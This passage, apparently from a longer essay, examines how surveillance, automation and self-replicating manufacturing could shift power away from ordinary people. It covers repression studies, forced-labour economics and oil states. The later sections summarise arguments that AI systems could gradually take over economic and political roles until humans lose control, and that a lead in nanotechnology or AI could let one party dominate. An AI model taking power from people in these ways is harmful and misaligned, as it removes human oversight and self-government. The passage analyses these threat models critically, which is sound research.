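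They also found that repression improved the technology. Firms that won a police contract after local unrest had produced about 49 per cent more software two years later, including products for shops and other businesses, and became three times as likely to start exporting.

When software searches for a rare kind of person, it can flag mostly innocent people even if it is seldom wrong. Suppose that 1,000 people in a city of 10 million are planning a protest, and that a program judges 99 per cent of people correctly. It flags 990 of the planners and about 100,000 people who have planned nothing. To jail everyone on the list, the government would need about a hundred times as many cells as there are planners. But it could stop them all from boarding a train at once, and the mistakes would cause it little trouble.

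### Arrests instead of clinics

Better information may also change what rulers do for people who obey. In *To Repress or to Co-opt*, Xu (2020) describes a dictator who can't tell the few radicals determined to oppose him from the many moderates who are merely dissatisfied, because people hide their opinions from him. He therefore spends money on services for everyone, which satisfies the moderates and isolates the radicals. If surveillance identifies the radicals, he can arrest them and save the money.

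Imagine a county with 100 radicals. Clinics and farm subsidies that would keep everybody else content cost 10 million dollars, and holding one prisoner costs 10,000. If the police can only narrow the suspects to 5,000 people, arresting them all costs 50 million, so the clinics and subsidies are cheaper. If the police have the 100 names, the arrests cost 1 million. Arrests become the cheaper option once the list is shorter than 1,000 names.

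Xu tested this with the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that the Chinese government began funding in 2001. The project started with population databases, identity tracking and internet monitoring, and later added street cameras. Counties completed it at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had the system with changes in those that did not yet have it. After a county got the system, its spending on public security and its number of political prisoners rose, while its spending on welfare and agriculture fell.

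The counties that got the system first may have been those expecting trouble, which would have arrested more people anyway. Xu tried several ways of adjusting for this and got similar results, though no statistical adjustment can rule it out. If he is right, surveillance leads rulers to replace payments with threats, so they rely more on coercion even where nobody has acquired a new weapon.

The political scientist Anita Gohdes found a related pattern in Syria, a much more violent setting. In "Repression Technology" (2020), she used software to sort records of killings by the government into those aimed at particular people and those that were indiscriminate. Where the government left the internet on, a larger share of the killings were targeted. Where it restricted access, opponents found it harder to organise, but the government also lost information about them and killed more indiscriminately.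 In an earlier study, Gohdes had found that internet shutdowns coincided with more killing by the state.

Her evidence shows only an association, and the government may have cut the internet in places it already meant to bombard. An outage also makes killings harder to document, although she corrected for missing records in the earlier study. The pattern fits the formula for the farmers, since a government that could read its opponents' messages had less need to punish at random. This made people who did nothing safer but put those who organised in more danger.

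### Why people put up with cameras

People hated the Stasi partly because it worked through their friends. In his 2023 paper, Xu argues that digital surveillance causes less resentment because it doesn't require people to betray each other. He had more than 500 students at two Chinese universities each read a description of campus life with either digital surveillance, human informers or no surveillance. Reading about informers clearly lowered students' trust in other people and their belief that the government was legitimate. Reading about digital surveillance lowered trust only slightly and had no clear effect on that belief.

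Both kinds of surveillance made the students less willing to speak out or protest, mainly by changing what they expected of others. A student who thought that the authorities were watching expected fewer people to join a protest, which made joining more dangerous. The students were answering a questionnaire about an imagined situation, and they had some reason to be careful about what they told a researcher. Still, their answers suggest that automating mass surveillance removes the hostility it creates toward rulers but still leaves people afraid.

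Recent work makes public reactions look less settled. Chen and Zhan (2025) argue in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance* that people weigh the benefits of surveillance against its risks, so their reaction depends on how intrusive it is and whether they realise that the state wants it for control. Many people may not realise this, because authoritarian governments conceal much of their digital control and use propaganda to make the rest seem normal (Guo and Kostka, *Knowing Is Disturbing*).

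Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance*, argue that monitoring makes people in China follow everyday rules more closely, but that the effect fades as they learn how rarely violators are punished. If so, a ruler can't rely on cameras alone. He also has to keep punishing people, which requires enforcers unless software can do that too.

### Surveillance in democracies, with and without nanotechnology

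In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems for surveillance and policing, including number-plate readers in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain and the platform that Chinese police use in Xinjiang. They found that many of the features that help authoritarian practices were the same in democracies and dictatorships, although they had expected them to differ greatly. These shared features included police use of data that other departments had collected, and human supervisors who provided little real oversight.

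Sania and colleagues chose systems that were already controversial and had to rely on public documents about secretive programmes, so their study can't show how often such systems lead to abuse. It does suggest that a democracy is protected mostly by its courts and elections, and very little by its software. An elected government that wanted to rule by force would already have much of the equipment to do so.

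Sparrow expected nanotechnology to extend this trend. He dismissed assemblers as science fiction and considered only smaller cameras, microphones and tracking chips, with more computer memory to store what they collect. Eventually, almost every manufactured object might carry a chip that a scanner could read from a distance. He thought this would help authoritarian governments stifle dissent, and that companies would watch people just as closely. He also doubted the fear that nanotechnology would mainly help terrorists, because he expected governments to guard the military versions jealously.

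Sparrow thought rulers would still depend on the ruled, because they would need armies and because no modern society can function if nearly everyone withdraws their labour. But technology could make it harder for any smaller group to resist successfully. This seems right, and it would be a serious loss, because successful movements have rarely involved anything close to a majority.

Thomas Cowper, a New York state police officer, took nanofactories more seriously. In *Molecular Manufacturing and 21st Century Policing* (2006), he argued that limiting what the police may use would not necessarily protect anyone's liberty, because frightened people demand security and someone else will provide it if the police can't. His example was the American Border Patrol, a private group that was already flying camera drones along the Mexican border. With nanofactories, vigilantes could arm themselves like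 soldiers. He wrote that, of all the bodies that might keep order, only the civil police swear to uphold everybody's liberties. He proposed a policing network including the police, the army, private firms and citizens.

Cowper was right that banning one user of surveillance leaves others free to use it. But an oath is weak protection, as secret police forces have sworn oaths too. His network would also give many more organisations access to surveillance, and he does not explain who would stop them from misusing it together. His most interesting idea is to include ordinary citizens, who might then watch the police.

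### Watching the rulers

In *The Transparent Society* (1998), the physicist and novelist David Brin made the best-known case for letting ordinary people watch those who watch them. He asked readers to imagine two cities with cameras on every lamp post and very little street crime. In the first city, the pictures go only to the police. In the second, anyone can look through any camera in a public place, including those inside police headquarters. Brin thought that cameras would spread whatever the law said, and that privacy laws would mostly stop ordinary people from watching while the powerful continued to. He therefore urged people to insist on being able to look back.

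Events have partly proved him right. In May 2020 the Minneapolis police announced that a man had died after a "medical incident". A 17-year-old, Darnella Frazier, had filmed the officer Derek Chauvin kneeling on George Floyd's neck for about nine minutes, and a jury convicted Chauvin of murder the next year. Without her video, people might well have accepted the police account.

Other films have had less effect. In 1991 George Holliday filmed Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King, and a jury acquitted them of almost every charge, although a federal court later convicted two of them. In 2014 a bystander filmed a New York officer with his arm around the neck of Eric Garner, who died. A grand jury declined to charge the officer, and he kept his job for five more years.

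When the police control the cameras, the effect may be smaller still. David Yokum and colleagues (2019) assigned body cameras at random among more than 2,000 officers in Washington, DC, and found no detectable effect on use of force or complaints. Since Floyd's death, American police have continued to shoot and kill about a thousand people a year. Filming gives courts and voters better evidence, which they still have to act on.

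### Equal information when only one side can punish

The security expert Bruce Schneier objected to Brin on these grounds in "The Myth of the 'Transparent Society'" (2008). A policeman who demands to see your identity card can look you up, detain you or search your car. If he shows you his card in return, you know his name, but you can't do any of those things to him. Giving both sides the same information may even widen the gap between them, because it is more useful to the side that can act on it.

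Brin replied that people had won their existing freedoms by holding the powerful to account, and that hiding had never protected them for long. That is a good answer in a country with independent courts, where a citizen who films a crime can get the state to punish it, but it doesn't help much where the criminal appoints the judges. In 2013, a Syrian military photographer known as Caesar smuggled out more than 50,000 photographs, many showing people who had died in government custody. Bashar al-Assad ruled for another eleven years. The photographs helped convict one of his former intelligence officers, Anwar Raslan, in 2022, but only because Raslan had moved to Germany.

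Schneier's example leaves out one advantage citizens gain from seeing each other, which is that they can tell when a protest is large enough to lower each person's risk of arrest. Suppose a government can arrest 500 people a night. If 400 people protest and the cameras identify them all, it can arrest them all. If 50,000 protest, each runs a 1 per cent risk of arrest that night, even though the government knows all their names. Xu's students were less willing to protest because they expected few others to join, and an open camera feed that showed a full square might have changed their minds. Transparency therefore helps protesters most when there are already more of them than the government can arrest. Nearly every movement begins as a small group, and small groups are better off with secrecy.

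The limit of 500 arrests comes from the number of police officers and cells, and automated penalties could remove it. In June 2022, people who had lost access to their savings in several rural Chinese banks planned to protest in the city of Zhengzhou. The health codes on their phones, which the government used to control Covid, turned red, which barred them from trains and public buildings. Officials had changed the codes of 1,317 depositors, which required no arrests. A red code stops people only if guards at the station enforce it, but a locked gate could enforce it without guards, as Brey's speed bump enforces a speed limit without police.

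The same episode shows why rulers may still have to be careful. News of the red codes caused an outcry, and the city disciplined five officials. The Council on Foreign Relations published an account of this "dictator's digital dilemma", in which leaders who use digital repression risk a public backlash. But other officials decided on the punishment in Zhengzhou, so the depositors could expose what had been done to them but depended on somebody higher up to act. Noema's *China's 'responsive' authoritarianism* reports a similar result from a study of local officials' microblogs, which may have improved public services but left the balance of power between officials and citizens largely unchanged.

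## Whether rulers need the work of the ruled

A ruler who can identify every protester still has a reason to go easy on them if he depends on their work. A king who jails all his miners, for example, gets no coal. Drexler feared that machines would remove this restraint and let a state discard its people. Whether he was right depends partly on why rulers have forced people to work, and on what they did with people whose work they didn't want.

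### Crusoe, Friday and the revolver

In the 1870s Eugen Dühring, a Berlin lecturer popular among German socialists, taught that political force comes first in history and that economic arrangements follow from it. His example was Robinson Crusoe, who makes Friday his slave "sword in hand". Karl Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels, in *Anti-Dühring* (1877), asked why Crusoe would enslave him. If Friday can grow ten sacks of grain a year and needs six to live, Crusoe gains four sacks. If Friday could grow only six, Crusoe would gain nothing. Engels concluded that force was only the means to economic gain. Slavery also requires some existing wealth, because Crusoe needs tools for Friday to work with and food to keep him alive until the harvest.

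Engels thought that early peoples killed their prisoners of war because a captive couldn't produce more than he ate, and made them work instead once captives could. He called this an advance even for the slaves. His account doesn't fit every case, since the Iroquois adopted many captives to replace their own dead. But if he was even partly right, captives whose work had no value did not usually go free.

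Engels also asked where Crusoe got his sword. He argued that if Crusoe can find a sword on a desert island, Friday may turn up one morning with a loaded revolver, and then Crusoe has to do the work. In his view, whoever makes better weapons wins, and making them takes industry. He pointed out that English yards had built almost all of Russia's armoured warships and most of Germany's, and that only three steelworks in Europe could make the heaviest guns. The tsar had an enormous army but couldn't maintain it without borrowing from Western Europe.

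Engels's argument is a good answer to Dühring, but it shows only that armies depend on industry, not that industrial workers control armies. Krupp's steelworkers made guns for the Kaiser and had no say in how he used them. Engels also misjudged how weapons would develop. After the Franco-Prussian War he thought rifles and field guns were so good that further improvements would hardly matter, but within fifty years armies had machine guns, tanks and aircraft.

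Like Hume, Engels thought that force was on the side of the ruled. He expected conscription to make this obvious, because it taught workers to shoot. He predicted that they would one day turn on their commanders, and wrote of the army that "the machine refuses to work" at that point. Something like this happened in Petrograd in 1917, when conscripts joined the crowds they had orders to disperse. But his argument depends on soldiers being people who can refuse orders, so it would not hold for an army of machines.

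### Mills and landlords

Marx argued in *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847) that when people acquire new means of production, they change how they earn their living, and with it all their social relations. He wrote that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord", and the steam-mill, society with the industrial capitalist.

The hand-mill is a poor example, because feudal lords often hated hand-mills. They owned watermills and charged tenants for using them, so a peasant who ground corn at home cost them money. In 1331 the abbot of St Albans confiscated his tenants' hand-mills and paved his parlour with the stones. Rebels dug them up during the Peasants' Revolt of 1381. Here the lord's power determined which mill people used, rather than the mill determining who held power.

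Marx's fuller account of the factory, in the same book, is better than his slogan. He called machinery merely a productive force, no more an economic category than the ox that pulls a plough. The first large workshops came before the machines. Vagrants filled them, including retainers whom feudal lords had dismissed and peasants whom landowners had driven out to make room for pasture. Marx mocked the idea that workers had entered the workshop through a friendly agreement between equals.

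That history supports the objection to Engels that conquest and property law often come first. Engels insisted that private property grew out of trade and that force played no part, since a robber can only take what somebody already owns. This may be true of pots and cattle, but it describes large estates poorly. Twenty years after the Norman Conquest, Englishmen held only about a twentieth of England's land. Between the mid-eighteenth and mid-nineteenth centuries, Parliament passed about 4,000 acts enclosing common fields and wastes, and magistrates enforced them. Marx discussed such events at length in *Capital* (1867), where he wrote that force is itself an economic power.

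So Engels did not show that wealth always comes before force, but his point about Crusoe's motive still holds. Someone who uses force to make people work will stop when their work is no longer worth the trouble.

### When forcing people to work pays

The economist Evsey Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, revived an old explanation of why landowners often forced people to work instead of paying them wages. Suppose good land is free and a family can grow 100 sacks of grain on it. Nobody will work for a landlord for less than 100 sacks, so hiring people earns him nothing. If the law ties the family to his estate and he leaves them 50 sacks, he gains the other 50. Now suppose the country fills up until an extra family adds only 50 sacks and hungry people accept 50. Forcing them to work then gains him nothing over hiring them, and he can live by charging rent for the land.

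Domar concluded that a country can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work, but never all three. His main case was Russia, where peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. In between, Moscow fought long wars and gave its cavalrymen estates in return for service, while conquests along the Volga opened up better land for peasants to move to. The cavalrymen couldn't live off estates without peasants, so the state gradually took away the peasants' right to leave.

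He also doubted that progress would end slavery just because free people work better. Suppose a slave produces 80 and costs 30 to keep, while a free worker produces 100 and earns a wage of 60. Replacing the slave with the free worker would add 20 to output but 30 to costs, so the owner keeps the slave. Technical progress may raise the free worker's output, but it tends to raise his wage as well.

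Domar's theory fails in England after the Black Death of 1348. The plague killed so many people that labour became scarce and land plentiful, yet serfdom declined. Domar admitted that he had no satisfactory economic explanation and resorted to a political one.

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models an employer who buys "guns", which can mean armed guards, confiscated identity papers or friendly judges. A worker who rejects his terms gets whatever she could earn elsewhere, minus the harm the guns do to her as she escapes. If she accepts, the job succeeds with probability *a*, which depends on her effort, and he pays her only if it succeeds.

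Each unit of guns makes escape worse, so it lets the employer cut her wage for success by one unit. He saves that unit only when he would have paid it, which happens with probability *a*. He therefore buys guns, *g*, until the cost of one more unit equals the saving:

marginal cost of *g* = *a*

If that marginal cost is *g*, the employer uses 0.5 units of coercion on a worker who succeeds half the time and 0.8 on one who succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Coercion therefore rises with effort, and effort rises with the value of the work. A coerced worker in this model is worse off with a productive employer, whereas a free worker usually benefits from one. The coerced worker therefore has a reason to learn skills that would help her elsewhere, but no reason to become more useful to her current employer.

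A shortage of workers has two opposite effects on coercion. It raises the price of what forced workers produce, which encourages coercion, but it also raises what they could earn if they escaped, which discourages it. The amount of coercion depends on the gap between the two. Suppose a serf's work is worth 100 to his lord and the serf could earn 60 in a town. If plague raises these figures to 120 and 100, the gap falls from 40 to 20 and coercion declines. If it raises them to 140 and 70, the gap widens to 70 and coercion grows. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that the first pattern fits Western Europe, where peasants could leave for towns, and the second fits Eastern Europe, where towns were weak and lords could sell grain to the West.

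That explanation was plausible but untested. *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* (Klein and Ogilvie, 2018) tested it using data from 1757 on 11,670 villages in Bohemia, in what is now the Czech Republic. Serfs did more forced labour where there was more land per household. In most villages, 10 per cent more land per household went with 2 to 3.4 per cent more forced labour by people alone, and 5 to 10 per cent more by people working with draught animals. Nearby towns made almost no difference, probably because they restricted rural crafts and so gave runaways few jobs. The relationship weakened in the emptiest villages, where serfs needed nearly all their time to stay alive.

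All these villages had the same government, so differences between states can't explain the result. But the cause might run partly the other way, if harsh lords drove people out and left more land per household. A comparison within Bohemia also can't explain why Bohemia had serfs at all. Still, Domar's mechanism looks real. Economic growth has not abolished forced labour either. *Contagious Coercion* (Raster, 2023) cites an International Labour Organization estimate that at least 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021, 2.7 million more than in 2016.

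### Cotton and gunpowder

American slavery shows that a labour-saving machine can increase coercion. Before the 1790s, a worker might take a day to remove the seeds from a pound of short-staple cotton. Eli Whitney patented his cotton gin in 1794 and claimed that it could clean about fifty pounds a day. But no machine could pick cotton in the field. Faster cleaning made picking far more valuable, and planters wanted many more people to do it. The United States had about 700,000 slaves in 1790 and nearly 4 million in 1860.

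This fits Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model well, since the gin raised the value of a slave's work without making escape easier. It also fits Engels's claim that American slavery rested far less on force than on the English cotton industry. He wrote that where nobody grew cotton or bred slaves for the cotton states, slavery died out by itself because it did not pay.

The last part is wrong. New York had about 21,000 slaves in 1790, and it took laws passed in 1799 and 1817 to free them all, with the last freed in 1827. Demand for cotton explains why planters wanted slaves, but it was patrols, whips and fugitive slave laws that kept the slaves from leaving. Domar could not explain why the North used so few slaves when it also had plenty of land. Slavery in the South was still profitable when it ended, after a war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers.

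The Atlantic slave trade tests Engels's claim about weapons as well as his claim about motives. By the end of the eighteenth century, British ships carried perhaps 150,000 to 200,000 guns a year to Africa. Historians disagree about whether those guns drove enslavement (Radburn 2021, *The British gunpowder industry and Atlantic slavery, c.1701-1807*). *The gun-slave hypothesis and the 18th century British slave trade* (Whatley 2017) compares annual British shipments of gunpowder with British purchases of slaves from 1699 to 1807. If gunpowder was just another good that slave sellers wanted, shipments and purchases should rise in the same year. If captors used it to seize people, an unusually large shipment should lead to more captives the year after, because raids and marches to the coast take time.

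He found the delayed effect. To check that gunpowder caused it, he looked at the ends of European wars, when British powder mills had spare capacity and powder became cheap for reasons unrelated to Africa. From this, he estimated that 10 per cent more gunpowder led to nearly 2 per cent more captives the following year. More captives then attracted more gunpowder for another two or three years, which made the trade a cycle.

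The evidence is weaker than Whatley's summary suggests. He repeated the test with 17 other goods, and four of them also appeared to increase enslavement, when chance alone would give one or two such results. One was wrought iron, which may have included firearms, but that can't explain the result for another, glass. Spare capacity in the powder mills also predicted shipments less strongly than statisticians usually want. Guns probably had a moderate effect on enslavement, though its size is uncertain.

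Guns reached Africans, as the revolver reaches Friday in Engels's example, but slave raiders could buy them too. Africans also used guns to defend themselves, especially from behind walls, but the balance still seems to have favoured the raiders, who had captives to sell for more powder. Whatley's study also counts against Engels's idea that slavery was an advance for captives. If Whatley is right, many of them would never have been taken prisoner without the demand for their work. Defenders of the British trade had argued, much like Engels, that African victors were sparing prisoners they might justly have killed. The abolitionist Thomas Clarkson answered that the slave trade had caused the wars.

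### When nobody wants the work

Engels's argument about motives and Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model both imply that a fully automated economy should have no slaves or serfs. In Engels's example, Crusoe will stop coercing Friday if machines can do all of Friday's work at lower cost. In the model, an employer who wants no effort from workers has no reason to buy guns.

Coercion could increase before it disappears, however. For example, a worker's forced labor might be worth 100 when she could earn 60 elsewhere as a free worker. If machines then take most of the ordinary jobs, she might earn only 10 elsewhere, while her forced labor, perhaps in a mine that is awkward for robots, is still worth 70. The gap has grown from 40 to 60, so coercion should increase even though her work is worth less than before. It disappears only when machines can do the mining too.

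Engels expected industry to end class rule. He argued that earlier societies had needed a few people to manage public affairs because everyone else was too busy working. Modern production could give everybody enough free time to take part, so every ruling class had become superfluous and would fall, however much force it had. But he assumed that workers would remain indispensable. If machines do the work, the workers are superfluous too, and his theory doesn't explain why the rulers, who have the weapons, would be the ones to lose power.

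His own examples suggest that people whose work is unwanted are at risk. He mentioned Scottish landlords who turned farmland into sheep-runs. In the Highland Clearances of the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, landowners evicted thousands of tenants because sheep farming was more profitable than renting to them. He also acknowledged that some conquerors had exterminated or driven out whole populations, but he treated these as isolated cases.

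In a 2006 article on settler colonialism, the historian Patrick Wolfe argued that colonisers exploited people when they wanted their labour and tried to get rid of them when they wanted their land. Both happened as cotton growing spread in the American South-East. In the 1830s the US government forced the Cherokee and other peoples out of the region, partly to open their land to cotton. About 16,000 Cherokee went west and perhaps 4,000 died. Planters then filled much of the region with slaves, and guarded them closely because they were worth so much money.

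The economists Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie argued in *Southern Paternalism and the American Welfare State* (1999) that Southern planters had long used their influence in Congress to weaken federal welfare programmes, because poor farm workers with no other support had to stay loyal. The mechanical cotton picker arrived in the 1940s, and by the end of the 1960s machines picked nearly all the cotton. Planters no longer needed to keep their workers, so they opposed welfare less strongly and were glad to see people leave for Northern cities.

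As Southern planters came to need fewer cotton pickers, one kind of coercion declined, but the planters did not become kinder. In late 1962, officials in Leflore County, Mississippi, where Black residents were trying to register to vote, stopped distributing federal surplus food to about 22,000 people, most of them Black. A generation earlier, employers would have worried about starving their own cotton pickers. Yet Black Southerners gained the vote in 1965, as their field labour was losing its value. They had organised, and their allies elsewhere in the country controlled a stronger government than Mississippi's. People can evidently gain power while their work becomes less necessary, if somebody powerful has another reason to side with them.

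Abundance might give the owners of machines a reason to support people whose work they don't need. If machines produced ten times as much as the world does now, their owners could give everyone today's average income with a tenth of the output, and even a mildly generous elite might do it. But abundance would also make it cheaper to keep people out with guarded fences. The Marxist account therefore predicts an end to exploitation without predicting what replaces it. I expect owners to treat unneeded people worst where those people live on land the owners want or look dangerous.

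### States that live on oil

Some governments already need much less from their people than most do. A government that sells oil can pay its soldiers and officials without taxing farms or factories, and a fairly small workforce can run the wells. Michael Ross's "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for income and several other factors.

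Ross found some support for three explanations. Oil governments tax little and spend freely, so people make fewer demands on them. They can also afford larger security forces. And oil can make a country rich without moving its people into the industrial and service jobs where workers elsewhere learned to organise. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), he added that the political damage appeared only around 1980. Before governments nationalised their oil industries, mostly in the 1970s, foreign companies had kept much of the profit.

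Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that Saudi Arabia and Denmark differed in many ways long before anyone found oil. They followed each country over time, in some cases from 1800, instead of comparing countries with each other, and found that countries generally did not become less democratic as their income from oil and minerals rose. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that such long histories hide the change in the 1970s, and that afterwards oil did make a move to democracy less likely.

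Both sides may be largely right, because keeping a dictator in power is different from creating one. There is fairly good evidence that oil money protects existing autocrats, but only weak evidence that it destroys established democracies. Most of the Gulf monarchies predate their oil exports. Norway was a secure democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is.

Rulers with oil income have also differed widely in how they treat citizens whose work they don't need. In Equatorial Guinea, President Teodoro Obiang had been in power for sixteen years when a large offshore oil field was discovered in 1995. The country became one of the richest in Africa per person, but a 2006 survey found about three quarters of the population below the national poverty line. Kuwait gives its citizens free health care, subsidised housing and government jobs. When protests broke out in Oman in 2011, the sultan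 promised 50,000 new public-sector jobs within days. Oman did not depend much on the protesters' work, but they could cause trouble.

Foreigners make up nearly nine tenths of Qatar's population, and the country couldn't function without their work. But like the foreigners who build and clean the other Gulf states, they have almost no political power, because they can't easily withhold that work. Strikes are illegal for them, and the government can deport anyone who organises one. Iran's oil workers had more power, although they were a tiny part of the population. Their strikes in late 1978 cut off most of the country's exports and helped to bring down the shah.

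### From oil to AI

In "Is Democracy a Fad?" (2021), Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, pointed out that democracy was rare for most of recorded history and has been common for only about two centuries. Its spread followed industrialisation, which gathered workers in cities and made strikes and uprisings more damaging to elites. If machines did the work and the policing, elites would have less reason to share power and could suppress revolts more easily. Garfinkel therefore thought democracy would probably become less common in the long run.

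The argument that democracy depends on rulers needing people's work is a good reason not to treat democracy as permanent, but there has been only one industrial revolution to learn from. Literacy, incomes, ideas about equality and methods of war all changed at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Trade unions have lost members in most rich democracies since the 1980s, and workers there still vote. But they also still work, so this is little evidence of what would happen if they didn't.

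Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine give a more specific warning based on the comparison with oil in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They expect companies to replace their most junior staff with AI first, then more senior staff, and eventually even executives. Governments and companies would then earn their money from AI instead of from people, and so would lose their reason to invest in schools, health and everything else that makes people productive. Drago and Laine recommend stronger democratic institutions, AI tools that ordinary people own and control, and better defences against the dangers of AI, which would leave less excuse for centralising it.

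The oil comparison supports part of this. A government whose money comes from a few data centres may well tax and consult its citizens less. But the conclusion is less certain for AI than for oil. Oil rulers can do well while their own people stay poor because they hire foreign companies and sell to foreign customers. Whether the owners of AI could do well in a world of poor people depends on how much they would still need to trade with them. AI is worse than oil in another respect, because it could do the work of the soldiers that every oil dictator has needed and had to pay.

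Governments also spend money on people for reasons other than the incentive to invest in workers. The United States spends about a third of its federal budget on Social Security and Medicare, mainly for retired people. Pensioners vote in large numbers, their children would otherwise have to support them, and most voters expect to be old one day. A population that lost its jobs to AI could still vote in large numbers, for as long as elections mattered, but it would not have a large working population to support it.

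*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues, argues more broadly that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not run without humans. A company needs customers and staff, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and an idea needs people to spread it. If AI gradually takes over these roles, people could lose power without anyone seizing it. Firms that insist on human managers would lose business to firms that automate, which could then pay for lobbying and advertising that make automation easier still. They think that humanity as a whole, including the rich, could permanently lose control in this way.

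Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was sceptical of the priorities in both works in a 2025 essay on how to mitigate these dangers. He doubted that the loss of valuable work would lead to mass starvation or disempower all humans, although he thought a smaller group might well end up with much more of the power. He suggested more targeted measures, such as giving individuals AI advisers that really act in their interests. His reply is strongest against the idea that everybody loses, and much less reassuring for people who own nothing. If AI systems do what their owners want, a shareholder can tell them to stop lobbying, and competition alone doesn't explain why all shareholders would fail to.

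Owning capital may not be enough to keep power either. Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, argued in "Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment" (2025) that people who only collected dividends would slowly lose control to the AI systems managing their property, much as European aristocrats lost ground to industrialists. Engels described the same decline in France, writing that by 1789 the nobleman had lost all his social functions but still drew payment for them and still had political force on his side. Within four years, revolutionaries, who were the people doing the work, had abolished his feudal dues without compensation.

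## Whether one group could do without everyone else

A ruler whose machines do all the work at home may still need foreigners for oil, chips or medicines, and they can stop selling if he attacks them. A group that can produce what it needs without trade, a condition called self-sufficiency or autarky, has less to lose by using force because an embargo can't hurt it. It still has to fear other armies, unless it is so far ahead that no rival could fight back. Some writers think nanofactories could give their first owner both self-sufficiency and such a lead.

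### What a ten-day lead is worth

Suppose that a nanofactory copies itself every day, and that every copy does the same. After 30 days there are 2³⁰ of them, or about 1.07 billion, one for every eight people alive. *Molecular Manufacturing*, an essay published at Dartmouth College, takes this example from Treder and Phoenix and admits that it is probably extreme. A rival who started ten days later would have about a million, so the leader would have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many. In general, a lead of L days gives an advantage of

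2^(L/T)

where T is the number of days a factory takes to copy itself. If copying took a month, the same ten-day lead would be worth only 26 per cent.

A shortage of feedstock would stop the doubling early. Each copy of Drexler's ten-kilogram factory needs at least ten kilograms of something like propane. On day 28 the new copies would need about 1.3 million tonnes, and the world produces only about 0.8 million tonnes of propane and butane a day. A group that could buy a thousandth of that output would run short on day 18. After that, it could add only a fixed number of factories each day.

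The table assumes that the leader and the rival can each get 800 tonnes a day, enough for 80,000 new factories.

| Day | Leader's factories | Rival's factories | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 131,000 | 128 | 1,024 to 1 |
| 20 | 371,000 | 1,024 | 362 to 1 |
| 27 | 931,000 | 131,000 | 7 to 1 |
| 60 | 3.6 million | 2.8 million | 1.3 to 1 |

The leader therefore has about three weeks to use an overwhelming advantage. At 1,024 to 1, it would win almost regardless of how decisive conflict is. Even if m, which measures decisiveness in Hirshleifer's formula, were 0.5, it would get 97 per cent of the prize. With the same m and an advantage of 1.3 to 1, it would get 53 per cent.

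Energy is another limit. If each kilogram of product took 100 kilowatt-hours, 800 tonnes a day would need 3.3 gigawatts, the output of about three large nuclear reactors. The factories could make solar panels to supply this power, but they would then make fewer copies of themselves.

Design and testing may be the tightest limits. Even with a million nanofactories, somebody has to design the weapons, find their faults and test the corrected versions. If that takes six months, a rival ten days behind will have nearly as many factories as the leader by the time the first weapon works.

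### Yudkowsky on the first owner

Hanson wrote to a mailing list in 1999 that he found it hard to take seriously the fear of a small laboratory or country taking over the world. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He expected a sudden takeover to require at least a small country or a very large laboratory, and more likely a large country. He thought a small laboratory could do it only if AI was already doing part of the design work. But he thought even crude nanotechnology might be enough, because anyone who could sneak devices past the guards on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and cause small explosions in exactly the right places, could conquer most countries.

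In "Total Nano Domination", a 2008 essay reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Yudkowsky asked why no country had used an early lead in computing to take over the world. He answered that computer pioneers depended on suppliers. Someone who wrote better software still had to buy chips from Intel and electricity from a utility, and couldn't improve either. A nanofactory that made its own parts and solar cells would have "swallowed" its supply chain, so its owner could use each improvement to make the next one without sharing any.

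Yudkowsky then raised good objections to his own argument. Self-replication comes in degrees, since a machine might make 99 per cent of its parts and still need an expensive chip from outside. By the time one country could make the last part, other countries could probably make most of the parts and would still have their nuclear missiles. The leading country would also need designs for weapons. He thought Drexler's technical book, *Nanosystems*, was suitably cautious except about debugging, where it assumed that broken parts would fail visibly, immediately and without side effects. For these reasons, he could believe that the technology would develop gradually and give nobody a sudden advantage.

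Yudkowsky was more worried about nanotechnology combined with digital minds. If computers could run copies of human researchers 10,000 times as fast as a brain, a lead of fifty minutes would give them nearly a year of thinking. That would greatly weaken the limit on design but not the limit on testing, because physical experiments would not run any faster. In a comment on "Total Tech Wars", Hanson's reply to him, Yudkowsky wrote that one party could probably dominate through nanotechnology only if its competitors refused to share their discoveries with each other. He thought one party could dominate through AI even if they did share. "Total Nano Domination" therefore makes only a conditional case for domination through nanotechnology alone.

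### Several self-sufficient powers

In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), Gubrud thought it unlikely that any country would gain a decisive lead in nanotechnology, and expected several powers to get it at about the same time. He argued that the cost of a project rises steeply the earlier a country wants to finish it, so even an enormous effort would gain a country only a few years, and others could follow more cheaply. During those years, nuclear weapons would deter an attack, and the leaders of a democracy would hardly want to attack a large country that had not provoked them.

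Like Treder, Gubrud thought that countries would lose a common interest in stability as trade shrank. They would also have new things to fight over, because their machines could exploit the oceans, Antarctica and space. If a factory could copy itself in fifteen minutes, a country that started an arms build-up an hour late would be four generations behind, at a disadvantage of 16 to 1. Gubrud thought that even a few-to-one advantage might be enough for a successful first strike, so he expected each side to want to start building first.

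Gubrud also saw that self-sufficiency for some countries could make others more dependent. Countries that live by selling labour or raw materials would lose their customers, and those that could not develop the technology themselves would have to ask for it. They might have to give political obedience in return, which would bring back something like the old empires. Treder also worried about big exporters such as China, which in 2005 was receiving more than 40 billion dollars a year in foreign investment. He thought violence might break out there if foreigners stopped buying its goods.

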